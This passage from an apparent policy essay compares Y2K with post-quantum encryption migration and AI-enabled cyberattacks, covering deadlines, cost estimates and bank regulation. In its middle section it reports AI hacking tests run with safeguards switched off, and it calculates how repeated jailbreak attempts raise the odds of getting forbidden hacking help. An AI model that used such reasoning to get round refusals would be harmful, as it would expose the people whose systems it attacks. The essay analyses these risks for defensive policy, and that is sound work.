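Quiggin's official sceptic, modelled on the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, would be paid to make the argument nobody else has an incentive to make. He notes that Pope John Paul II abolished the Church's version in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined. This is weak evidence that such a post can work, because the pope may simply have wanted more saints. Quiggin's more useful example is the courts, which give a lawyer even to defendants whom everybody considers guilty, because they don't expect volunteers. Governments can't count on volunteer sceptics either. Quiggin says in *An echo of Y2K* (Crooked Timber, 2009) that he noticed no self-described global warming sceptics among the supporters of fix on failure.

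An official who argued only against precautions would make the neglect of flood defences worse, so the official should challenge whatever the institution is already inclined to do, including nothing. Managers should also have to answer the objections in writing, because otherwise they could ignore them.

Managers would have some reason to fear overspending if they knew, before they spent the money, that an evaluation was required. Without a requirement, it may not happen. Quiggin observes that when everybody has supported a policy, few people want to learn that it cost too much. Mussington did ask whether the Y2K effort had been justified, in *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2002), but this was a research institute's study, not an evaluation required as a condition of the spending. Who does the evaluation also matters. After the 2009 flu pandemic, several countries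 regretted buying large stocks of vaccine they never used. *Handling Uncertainty and Ambiguity in the COVID-19 Pandemic* complains that the official international review ignored such critics.

Evaluation could also help with under-preparation. If an independent body regularly reported how much damage flood defences had prevented, voters would have some idea of what they were getting for their money, though nobody knows whether they would reward the spending.

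Quiggin also wanted English-speaking countries to rely less on lawsuits, though he admitted that earlier reforms had limited success. He wrote that fear of blame makes some officials overspend and others hide how they reached a decision so that they can deny responsibility. US Y2K laws protected honest disclosures and discouraged frivolous suits, but a manager who decided to leave a system alone also needed protection from their employer.

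One way to provide it would be to judge managers on the evidence they recorded at the time. If a system failed, the employer would ask whether that evidence had made it reasonable to leave the system alone, as long as somebody outside the department had checked the evidence. The manager in the earlier example could then save the company $1 million without fearing the loss of a $600,000 job.

This protection should cover the manager but not the company. If the company did not have to compensate the people its failure harmed, it would have a reason to skip worthwhile repairs. Managers who never looked for the fault should not be protected either, because they would then be safest not looking.

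## How do governments prepare when the date of failure is unknown?

Managers knew exactly when the Y2K bug might cause failures, but nobody knows when anyone will build a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Quantum computers use the physics of atoms and other tiny particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. Replacement encryption already exists, so governments have set their own deadlines for adopting it.

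### What a quantum computer could break

Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls, private messages and Wi-Fi networks, and helps to secure cars and electricity grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The part most at risk is *public-key encryption*, which has two uses. *Key establishment* lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and then use it to scramble the data they exchange. A *digital signature* lets a computer check who sent a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it.

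Both jobs rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In the widely used RSA system, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to work back from the answer to the primes. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this quickly by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7, divide each by 15 and note the remainder:

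7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, ...

The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5, so 15 = 3 × 5. RSA commonly uses numbers of more than 600 digits, and their patterns are far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A variant of Shor's method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system.

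Everyone who uses these systems would therefore become vulnerable at the same time, however good their software was. This is a common-mode failure in which the shared fault is in the mathematics. Attackers would still need time to break each key. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million qubits, its basic units, could break a common type of RSA key in under a week. At one key a week, a machine would break 52 a year, so its owner would probably choose valuable ones, such as a key that signs software updates for millions of devices.

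Attackers can also copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June, gives this as a reason to act before machines that can break the encryption exist. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, says that adversaries are already collecting such data. Digital signatures are less urgent in this respect, because an attacker who learns to forge them later cannot change the result of a check made in 2026.

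### When does the work have to start?

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule. An organisation is already late if:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until someone can break the encryption

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration will take 7, and the forecast is 12 years:

10 + 7 = 17 > 12

A record that the hospital sends in year 7, just before it finishes switching to the new encryption, must stay secret until year 17. Anyone who copied it can read it from year 12, five years too soon. Everything the hospital sends with the old encryption after year 2 is exposed too early in the same way. The hospital should have started switching five years ago, but it can still limit the damage by moving its most sensitive connections first.

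The answer depends heavily on the data. These invented examples use the same 7-year migration and 12-year forecast:

| Data | Must stay secret for | Secrecy plus migration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login code | A few minutes | 7 years | 5 years to spare |
| Hospital record | 10 years | 17 years | 5 years late |
| Name of a secret informant | 30 years | 37 years | 25 years late |

Even an instant migration would not protect the informant. Anyone who copied the encrypted name yesterday could read it in 12 years, and it should stay secret for 18 years after that.

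The rule leaves out the cost of migrating and the chance that anyone has copied the data. It also treats the forecast as a single number. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that someone would break a standard RSA key by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. On that estimate, an organisation that planned to finish migrating just before 2031 would have had a 50 percent chance of being too late. For important secrets, it makes more sense to plan to finish by a date when the chance of a break is still small.

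No such machine has appeared publicly. If that were the only news since 2015, Mosca's odds for a break by 2031 would now be:

(1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (1 − 1/7) = 42 percent

### Deadlines set by policy

The main American, British and EU deadlines are close together:

| Government | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Key establishment in federal agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | 31 December 2030 |
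| United States | Digital signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority work in organisations with valuable data or critical systems | 1 January 2031 |
| European Union | Member states begin the transition | End of 2026 |
| European Union | Critical infrastructure | End of 2030 |

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the American dates come from the June order. The European Commission published the EU's dates. For the remaining work, the British and EU timetables both run to 2035.

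These deadlines differ more in how binding they are than in their dates. The American order binds federal agencies but only offers guidance to private operators of critical infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. Britain's deadlines are advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The EU timetable sets out what member states "should" do, although in January 2026 the Commission proposed requiring them to include a transition policy in their national cybersecurity strategies. As with Y2K, governments do not own most of the vulnerable systems.

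Governments can also prepare by setting requirements for the equipment they buy. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. This rule keeps the government from buying equipment that it would have to replace a few years later.

A policy deadline can move, unlike 1 January 2000. A 2022 memorandum set the American target at 2035, and The Hacker News (2026) calculates that the June order made it four to five years earlier. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counts deadlines in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates. Earlier dates may be justified, but if enough agencies fall behind, managers could start to expect a postponement.

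If an agency uses the old encryption until the deadline at the end of 2030 and its data must stay secret for 10 years, Mosca's rule implies that the data is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before the end of 2040. Under the 2035 target, the encryption would have had to hold until the end of 2045.

### The warning of December 2026

The latest pressure came on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. OpenAI and Anthropic later confirmed that they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies said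 the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the new standards.

Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes one expert's inference that the discovery is an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If so, forecasts of quantum hardware may no longer be a reliable way to estimate how long the old encryption will last. But an attack can be mathematically important and still be far too slow to use, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

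ABC News reported in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) that the two companies responded by moving up the migration of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards for cryptography, told organisations to speed up, starting with high-risk systems. It also plans to publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms. Britain called for urgent action but kept its 2031 date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026).

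### Cost and progress

In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal migration would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. This is less than the $8.34 billion the government spent on Y2K, even before adjusting for inflation, but it excludes national security systems, which the Y2K figure included. The estimate also excludes private companies and predates the June order, so it does not account for the earlier deadlines. Agencies may pay more if they have to replace equipment early or compete for the same few specialists.

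Progress is uneven. Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026) says that MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found suppliers already shipping products with quantum-resistant key exchange, while signatures lagged. That is the better order, because quantum-resistant key exchange keeps data copied now from being read later. But signatures are built into many devices that are hard to update, so the extra year in the American timetable may not be enough. The compliance website Comply Defense, in *Post-Quantum Guidance*, says a GAO report indicates that federal agencies are behind, but gives no figures.

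### Is it too early to switch?

Some sceptics doubt that quantum computers will arrive any time soon. In 2025 the computer scientists Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus argued that published quantum factoring records had relied on numbers chosen to be easy to factor. They matched the records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. Their criticism is fair, but those records are a poor guide to how soon a large machine will work. The estimated size of the machine required has also shrunk. In 2019 Gidney and a colleague estimated that breaking an RSA key would take 20 million qubits, about 20 times Gidney's 2025 estimate. For an organisation that must keep secrets for 30 years, even a small chance that a quantum computer will arrive soon may be enough reason to prepare.

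A stronger reason for caution is that the replacements are new. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the NSA's urgency surprised him for this reason. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The two main standards NIST adopted, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, both rely on the mathematics of *module lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions), so moving everyone to them could replace one common-mode fault with another.

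This worry became more concrete on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some module-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The attack does mean that larger keys would add less protection against quantum computers than people had thought. The reviewers expect improvements to the attack but do not know whether these will threaten the standards.

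CIRG still recommends migrating, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. NIST remained confident in its standards (2026). CIRG also encourages *hybrids*, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had an independent 5 percent chance of being broken, the chance of both being broken would be 0.25 percent.

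Pairing an old method with a new one would add little protection against a quantum computer, which would break the old one. A second new method would be the best partner, but there are few to choose from. NIST picked HQC as a backup for key establishment in March 2025, but it was still unfinished in October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). For signatures, a finished alternative to ML-DSA does not use lattices, but its signatures take up 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA. Small devices may not have enough memory for these larger signatures.

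Early adopters may also have to pay twice if a new standard fails. They can reduce this risk through *cryptographic agility*, which means designing systems so that engineers can change the encryption without rebuilding everything else. Suppose a migration costs $10 million, and an extra $1 million spent on agility would cut the cost of a second one from $10 million to $2 million. The extra spending saves money on average if the chance of needing a second migration is above:

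1 ÷ (10 − 2) = 12.5 percent

The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than organisations are used to, which makes agility more valuable.

Rushing is also risky. Soghoian fears that a "Y2K-style upgrade" without the years of planning and testing could take important systems offline. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended a measured approach for most users but told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up. This is close to the mixed policy that would have suited Y2K, but how long data must stay secret now matters as much as the damage a breakdown would cause.

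### A failure that may stay hidden

When a Y2K repair failed, somebody usually noticed a wrong date or a stopped machine. But broken encryption keeps working normally for its users, and the attacker has a strong reason to keep the break secret. Britain kept its success against Germany's Enigma cipher machine secret for almost 30 years after the Second World War.

The absence of bad news is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a foreign government can already break a system, and a 5 percent chance that the public would have heard if it could. After hearing nothing, the official should still put the chance of a break at:

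(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) = 9.5 percent

Fix on failure is much less useful, because no repair can make copied data secret again. Starting late also has less of an advantage, since attackers can keep copying data while an organisation waits.

Engineers also cannot set a clock forward to see whether the new encryption will hold. They can test whether it works with their other software, but their confidence that it will resist attack comes mainly from experts trying and failing to break it. AI models are now used in these attempts too.

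Owners also have to act on evidence they cannot see. During Y2K, governments passed laws to encourage companies to share what they knew, but OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods because publishing them could help attackers. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, a question only people with access to classified information could answer. Officials could keep a private record of what they knew when they set each deadline and release it once the old encryption is out of use. Otherwise, people outside government won't be able to judge whether the rush was justified.

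## How have governments answered warnings of AI-enabled cyberattacks?

AI models can find ordinary programming faults as well as weaknesses in cryptography. Thousands of organisations run the same operating systems, web software and cloud services, so one fault in a popular product can leave all of them open to attack. The supplier can usually patch the fault, but every customer then has to install the patch. In 2026 governments and central banks warned that AI would help attackers find and use such faults faster than owners could patch them.

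If the warnings are right, an adversary could cause a common-mode failure, and governments would not know the date in advance. Most of the repairs are routine, so the difficulty is making enough of them in time without breaking anything.

### More faults to patch, and less time

Security researchers score published software faults for severity, and a score of nine or more out of ten counts as critical. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports about seven critical faults a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox web browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The bulletin cautions that such counts also rise as the software industry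 grows and more people look for faults, and seven weeks is a short period.

Suppose that one in 50 critical faults affects a particular company, and that the company takes 14 days to install each patch. At ten faults a day, the number of unpatched faults at any time is:

10 ÷ 50 × 14 = 2.8

At 20 a day it is 5.6. To get back to 2.8, the company has to install patches in seven days instead of 14.

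Attackers are also getting faster. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that the time system owners have to install a patch could shrink from weeks to hours. A company that patches in two weeks is safe if attackers need three weeks to exploit a newly published fault, but it is exposed for 13 days if they need one day. Publishing a patch can even help attackers by giving them clues about the fault, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

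Defenders can use the same models to find faults first. But a defender has to protect every system, while an attacker needs only one way in. If a bank has 100 systems and patches each one in time with a probability of 99 percent, the chance that it patches all of them in time is only:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 percent

The ESRB expected attackers to keep their advantage in the short to medium term. Banks have to wait for suppliers' patches, maintain old systems that weren't designed to be secure, and keep services running while they make changes.

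### How capable are the models?

The best public evidence of AI's hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated company networks and measures how far models get when they try to break in. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 percent of it on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, though the simulated company was small and weakly defended.

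AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with help from a security firm. Earlier networks had contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find, but this one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
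|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs are enough to show that the success was not luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network only 78 percent of the time, it would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The attack also cost little. In July, Aldasoro and colleagues had estimated that a full attack using Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000. The two costs are for different tasks, but they suggest that few attackers will be unable to afford an attack.

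The test conditions favoured the models, however. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) acknowledges that the results therefore do not show what an ordinary user could do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

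The missing security team may be the most important of these conditions, because a company that notices an intruder within an hour can still stop an attack that takes 15 hours. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting faults but hardly any better at avoiding detection, scoring 52 percent against 51. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

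OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results supported the rating. OpenAI explained in August that a model earns this rating if it can find and use serious unknown faults in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction.

Britain's NCSC responded the day AISI published the results. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". NCSC's main advice was to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

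### From the April meeting to the August letter

Officials began responding in April, the month Mythos was announced. American financial officials met the heads of large banks, and Reuters reported on 15 April that the European Central Bank (ECB) would question banks about the model. The International Monetary Fund also issued warnings. On 19 May the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information and map the risks that AI models posed to the financial sector.

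In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to patch faster and expose fewer systems to attack. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

AI companies had meanwhile tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI set up a similar scheme called Daybreak. Technology firms, security companies, banks and governments could use the models to find and repair faults before attackers had equally good tools. This is an efficient way to protect many people, because a supplier can repair its software once and send the patch to every customer.

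One weakness of the schemes was that the head start they gave defenders could not last long. Within weeks of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to all paying users over "the coming days". A company that takes 14 days to install a patch could not have finished installing its first one before the general release, although defenders had been using earlier models for months.

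After a general release, the public depends on the model's own safeguards. In tests that tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. That is a large improvement, but a determined user can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, eight attempts would have an even chance of getting at least one answer:

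1 − 0.915⁸ = 51 percent

Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers higher risk, so a user might lose access before the eighth attempt.

The other weakness was that access depended on a few companies and one government. According to the ESRB, the first participants were mostly American. The schemes later admitted some EU institutions, though not in every member state. Then Anthropic withdrew access to its latest models, citing American export controls, and a European bank that had planned its security work around the model had to find another tool. The ESRB concluded that EU institutions could not assume they would get early access to future models.

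On 7 July the ECB wrote to the heads of 110 lenders, asking them to assess their weaknesses and submit an action plan by 31 October. In a report published the same month, the ESRB called AI a structural increase in risk to the financial system and said that no fully effective defence yet existed. The report described three scenarios, from a local incident to a breakdown of the whole system. The ESRB deliberately gave no probabilities, so the scenarios can help a bank find gaps in its contingency plan but not decide how much to spend.

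In August more than 100 companies published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. A letter may get the attention of other companies' directors, as the US Senate's letters about Y2K seem to have done. But the European Central Bank could demand a written plan from each bank and check it.

### What had the banks delivered?

The ECB required the banks to submit plans by the end of October, but not to finish repairs by then. In its plan, each bank had to cover its security gaps, rank its most important computer systems and explain how it would strengthen their defences. On 7 December Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, said her staff were still assessing the plans and would then give the banks their findings, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The ECB has not published how many weaknesses the banks have repaired.

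A ranked list of systems is still useful, as the Y2K inventories were. Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats* reports that the ECB also plans to share good practices with the whole industry, which could save smaller banks some work.

The banks have a lot to do. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported in November that the ECB's latest regular review had found deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders and poor scores at nearly three-quarters. The high percentage is not surprising, because supervisors look for deficiencies, and some of them may be minor. The poor scores are more worrying, though they probably reflect the banks' condition before they wrote their plans. Next year's scores should show whether the plans made a difference.

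Some of the weaknesses are outside the banks' control. Suppliers were involved in about 20 percent of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, and several banks often use the same supplier. A bank can rank that supplier's system first on its list, but it still has to wait for the supplier to patch it.

The ECB's letter also covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. Pape (2026) suggested in *ECB tells banks* that American regulators might eventually make similar demands.

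At least one large bank has done much more than write a plan. In early December HSBC suspended all non-mandatory system changes and assigned all available technology staff to cyberdefence until the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026) says no specific incident prompted this. HSBC's freeze has an end date, like those of late 1999, but this threat has none. The bank may therefore have to either extend the freeze or resume the postponed work with the danger unchanged.

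### Hospitals, water companies and small firms

Organisations outside finance have had much less help. The ESRB lists technology firms, security companies, financial institutions and governments in its description of the restricted access schemes, but does not mention hospitals or water companies. Hospitals and water companies benefit indirectly when a large supplier fixes software they also use, unless their equipment is too old to receive the patch.

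In Britain, the NCSC has mostly offered warnings and advice. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed, and called for urgent investment. A hospital that bought cheap technology because it had little money will struggle to follow this advice unless somebody pays for the replacement.

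Small organisations also pay proportionately more for the same protection. The ESRB points out that some costs, such as software licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators, are not much lower for smaller organisations. If adequate security costs at least $2 million a year, that minimum is 0.02 percent of a bank's $10 billion revenue, but 4 percent of a smaller firm's $50 million. The ESRB suggests that financial institutions could share AI tools through the joint security groups some already belong to. Hospitals and water companies could do the same.

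There is also a case for spending public money on finding software faults. Finding a fault in widely used software benefits everyone who uses it, but the finder pays for the search. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore expect firms to spend too little on it and recommend coordinated scanning. The same reasoning supported publishing Y2K test results, and it is stronger for AI-enabled cyberattacks because an attacker can use one unprotected company to reach another.

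### When a patch causes the failure

A patch can stop a system from working, especially if nobody has time to test it first. In November 2026 several large organisations had outages within a week, and many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. The Week even linked the outages to a spree of panic buying (Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*). Three Associated Press reporters, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, set out what each organisation had said about the cause:

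| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage, with no further detail |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
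| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue |
| 17 November | NSA | Scheduled maintenance |

The companies and the government said there was no evidence of a cyberattack, and the Trump administration saw no sign that the outages were linked. Only the NSA's outage has a reported connection with AI. In October researchers had used AI to help find serious faults in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and officials had urged everybody to update it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including the NSA's, did not restart properly after this update.

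There is less evidence that the rush to patch faults found by AI caused the other disruptions. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage but did not say what the original network fix was for. Apple's update may have had nothing to do with security. The week's events therefore show that routine changes can disrupt very large organisations, but only one outage was reportedly caused by that rush.

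Banks provide clearer cases of security work interrupting a service, partly because some of them closed services on purpose. Shinhan Bank in Vietnam suspended online and mobile banking on 27 and 28 November to strengthen its systems. It sensibly kept branches open longer and waived fees for some counter transfers. Customers still had trouble logging in after the service returned. Japanese banks have also considered shutting services down in advance. A planned closure gives customers time to withdraw cash or make payments beforehand, unlike an unexpected failure.

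Standard Chartered gave its customers less warning. On 5 December it told Singapore's financial regulator that it was suspending online and mobile banking while it added security controls. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reports in *网安威胁正烧向银行？* (2026) that customers in parts of Asia and Africa lost access, and that the outage in Singapore lasted more than 24 hours. The bank later said it had detected unusual activity in its online banking, so the suspension may have been a response to a suspected attack as well as a precaution.

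Regulators can make the choice harder. Singapore allows each critical banking system only four hours of unplanned downtime in any 12 months. Standard Chartered's closure lasted at least 24 hours, although the limit may not apply to a shutdown the bank chooses. European rules require banks to test changes carefully before making them, and the ESRB accepts that this can delay urgent patches. Such rules made sense when a bank had weeks to install a patch, but regulators may now need to say when speed matters more.

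How long to test a patch depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that installing it untested has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000. A week of testing cuts that chance to 0.2 percent but leaves the bank exposed for seven more days, and a successful attack would cost $10 million. If the chance of an attack is 0.1 percent a day, the expected cost of testing first is:

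0.002 × $1 million + 7 × 0.001 × $10 million = $72,000

The bank should install the patch immediately. If the chance is only 0.01 percent a day, testing first costs $9,000 on average, and the bank should wait. Patching within hours is therefore good advice for systems that attackers can easily reach, but it could do more harm than good elsewhere.

The bank can often do better than either by installing the patch on a few machines first. If it tries 5 percent of them for a day, a bad patch does about a twentieth of the damage. At the higher risk of attack, the expected cost is:

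0.02 × 0.05 × $1 million + 0.001 × $10 million = $11,000

This assumes that any problem appears within the day and that the cost of a trial outage is proportional to the number of machines. Zeng Gang, who runs a Chinese financial research institute, recommended a similar approach in *渣打银行多地数字服务中断背后*, a newspaper article on the bank closures (李, 2026). He advised banks to test patches, install them in batches and keep a way to reverse them. The problem did not begin with AI. In one of the article's older examples, Britain's Co-operative Bank had to remove a new security feature from its app in 2023 because it kept causing outages.

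### Does the alarm serve the companies that raise it?

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, compared paying AI companies for protection from AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reports that other bankers share his frustration. An executive at a large American bank told reporters that the cost of upgrading old systems would cancel out all the savings the bank had expected from AI. Boston Consulting Group, which advises banks, estimated that quickly upgrading banks' encryption alone would cost $25 billion.

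The critics have good reason to be suspicious. An AI company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. 财联社 reports that Anthropic had recently completed the largest stock market flotation in history. Security firms and consultants can also sell more when their customers are frightened, as some did before 2000.

But a warning can still be true when someone profits from it. Dimon's complaint is about who gets paid, and it makes sense only if the danger is real. Much of the evidence also comes from people who do not sell the products. A government institute ran the Zero Energy test, although it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Firefox's developers repaired real faults, and the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. For Y2K, there was little independent testing of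 this kind while the money was being spent.

Shares in several security companies fell sharply after the Mythos announcement, apparently because investors thought AI would make the companies' products obsolete. Two of the companies were partners in Project Glasswing.

The critics have a stronger case when they question the products customers are buying, because evidence that the threat is real does not show that a particular product is worth its price. The NCSC says that established security practices would prevent nearly everything it has seen, which gives customers little reason to buy an expensive AI product before installing overdue patches.

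### Warnings and recorded harm

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September, three months after the Five Eyes warning, software companies were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. When the NCSC warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, experts had still not seen attackers exploiting faults as fast as new ones were being discovered.

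Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can be reconciled because, as Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of these attacks used new weaknesses. Attackers were using AI to find old weaknesses, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection between programs, faster than before. The attacks were also "noisy", which made them fairly easy to detect, though attacks using later tools may be harder to spot.

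Some of the recorded harm is serious. Attackers reportedly used AI-assisted hacking software to compromise the European Commission in October. In South Korea, 37 financial firms reported 40 hacking incidents between 30 September and 3 November, affecting about 473,000 items of personal information. Singapore put its financial sector on heightened alert after intruders stole customer data from two firms. Somebody also breached an unclassified CIA system in November, but the Associated Press could not establish who did it and did not report that the attacker used AI.

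The Korean figures come to slightly more than one incident a day. We can't tell whether that is an increase without the number for the same weeks of 2025, and the regulator did not say how many of the attacks involved AI. Official counts would be much more useful if they included both numbers.

None of these incidents stopped payments across a country or spread through the financial system, which is what the ESRB feared. This may be because defenders patched the most dangerous faults in time, because attackers have not yet learned to use the new models fully, or because the danger is smaller than officials think. Attackers still rely on old weaknesses, which fits all three explanations. So far, a company is more likely to be harmed through an old fault it failed to patch than through one that AI has just discovered.

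The NCSC's forecast of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure has a deadline of November 2028, so people can check it then. The forecast will have been wrong if no such attack has happened. Records should show how close any failed attempts came to succeeding, if the infrastructure's owners report them.

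## What does Y2K teach about governing advanced AI?

Some people fear much worse from advanced AI than cyberattacks. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the odds at more than 10 percent within ten years. Both statements appear in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026). Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, is a friend of both men.

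Several writers have compared warnings about advanced AI with Y2K. Some use the comparison to dismiss the warnings, while others use it to show what early action can achieve. They differ partly because they disagree about what happened in 2000.

### False alarm or successful rescue?

In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) suspects that somebody staged the AI alarm to win support for regulation, though he admits he has no direct proof. Part of his evidence is that Democrats in Congress already had bills written, but legislators often draft bills before events make them popular. He quotes a post that describes the supposed plan as frightening the public, demanding emergency rules, and making compliance so expensive that only a few large companies survive. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) says the leading companies want a cartel that would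 save them from financial collapse. He does think AI has real dangers, starting with its use to distort history and control what people believe.

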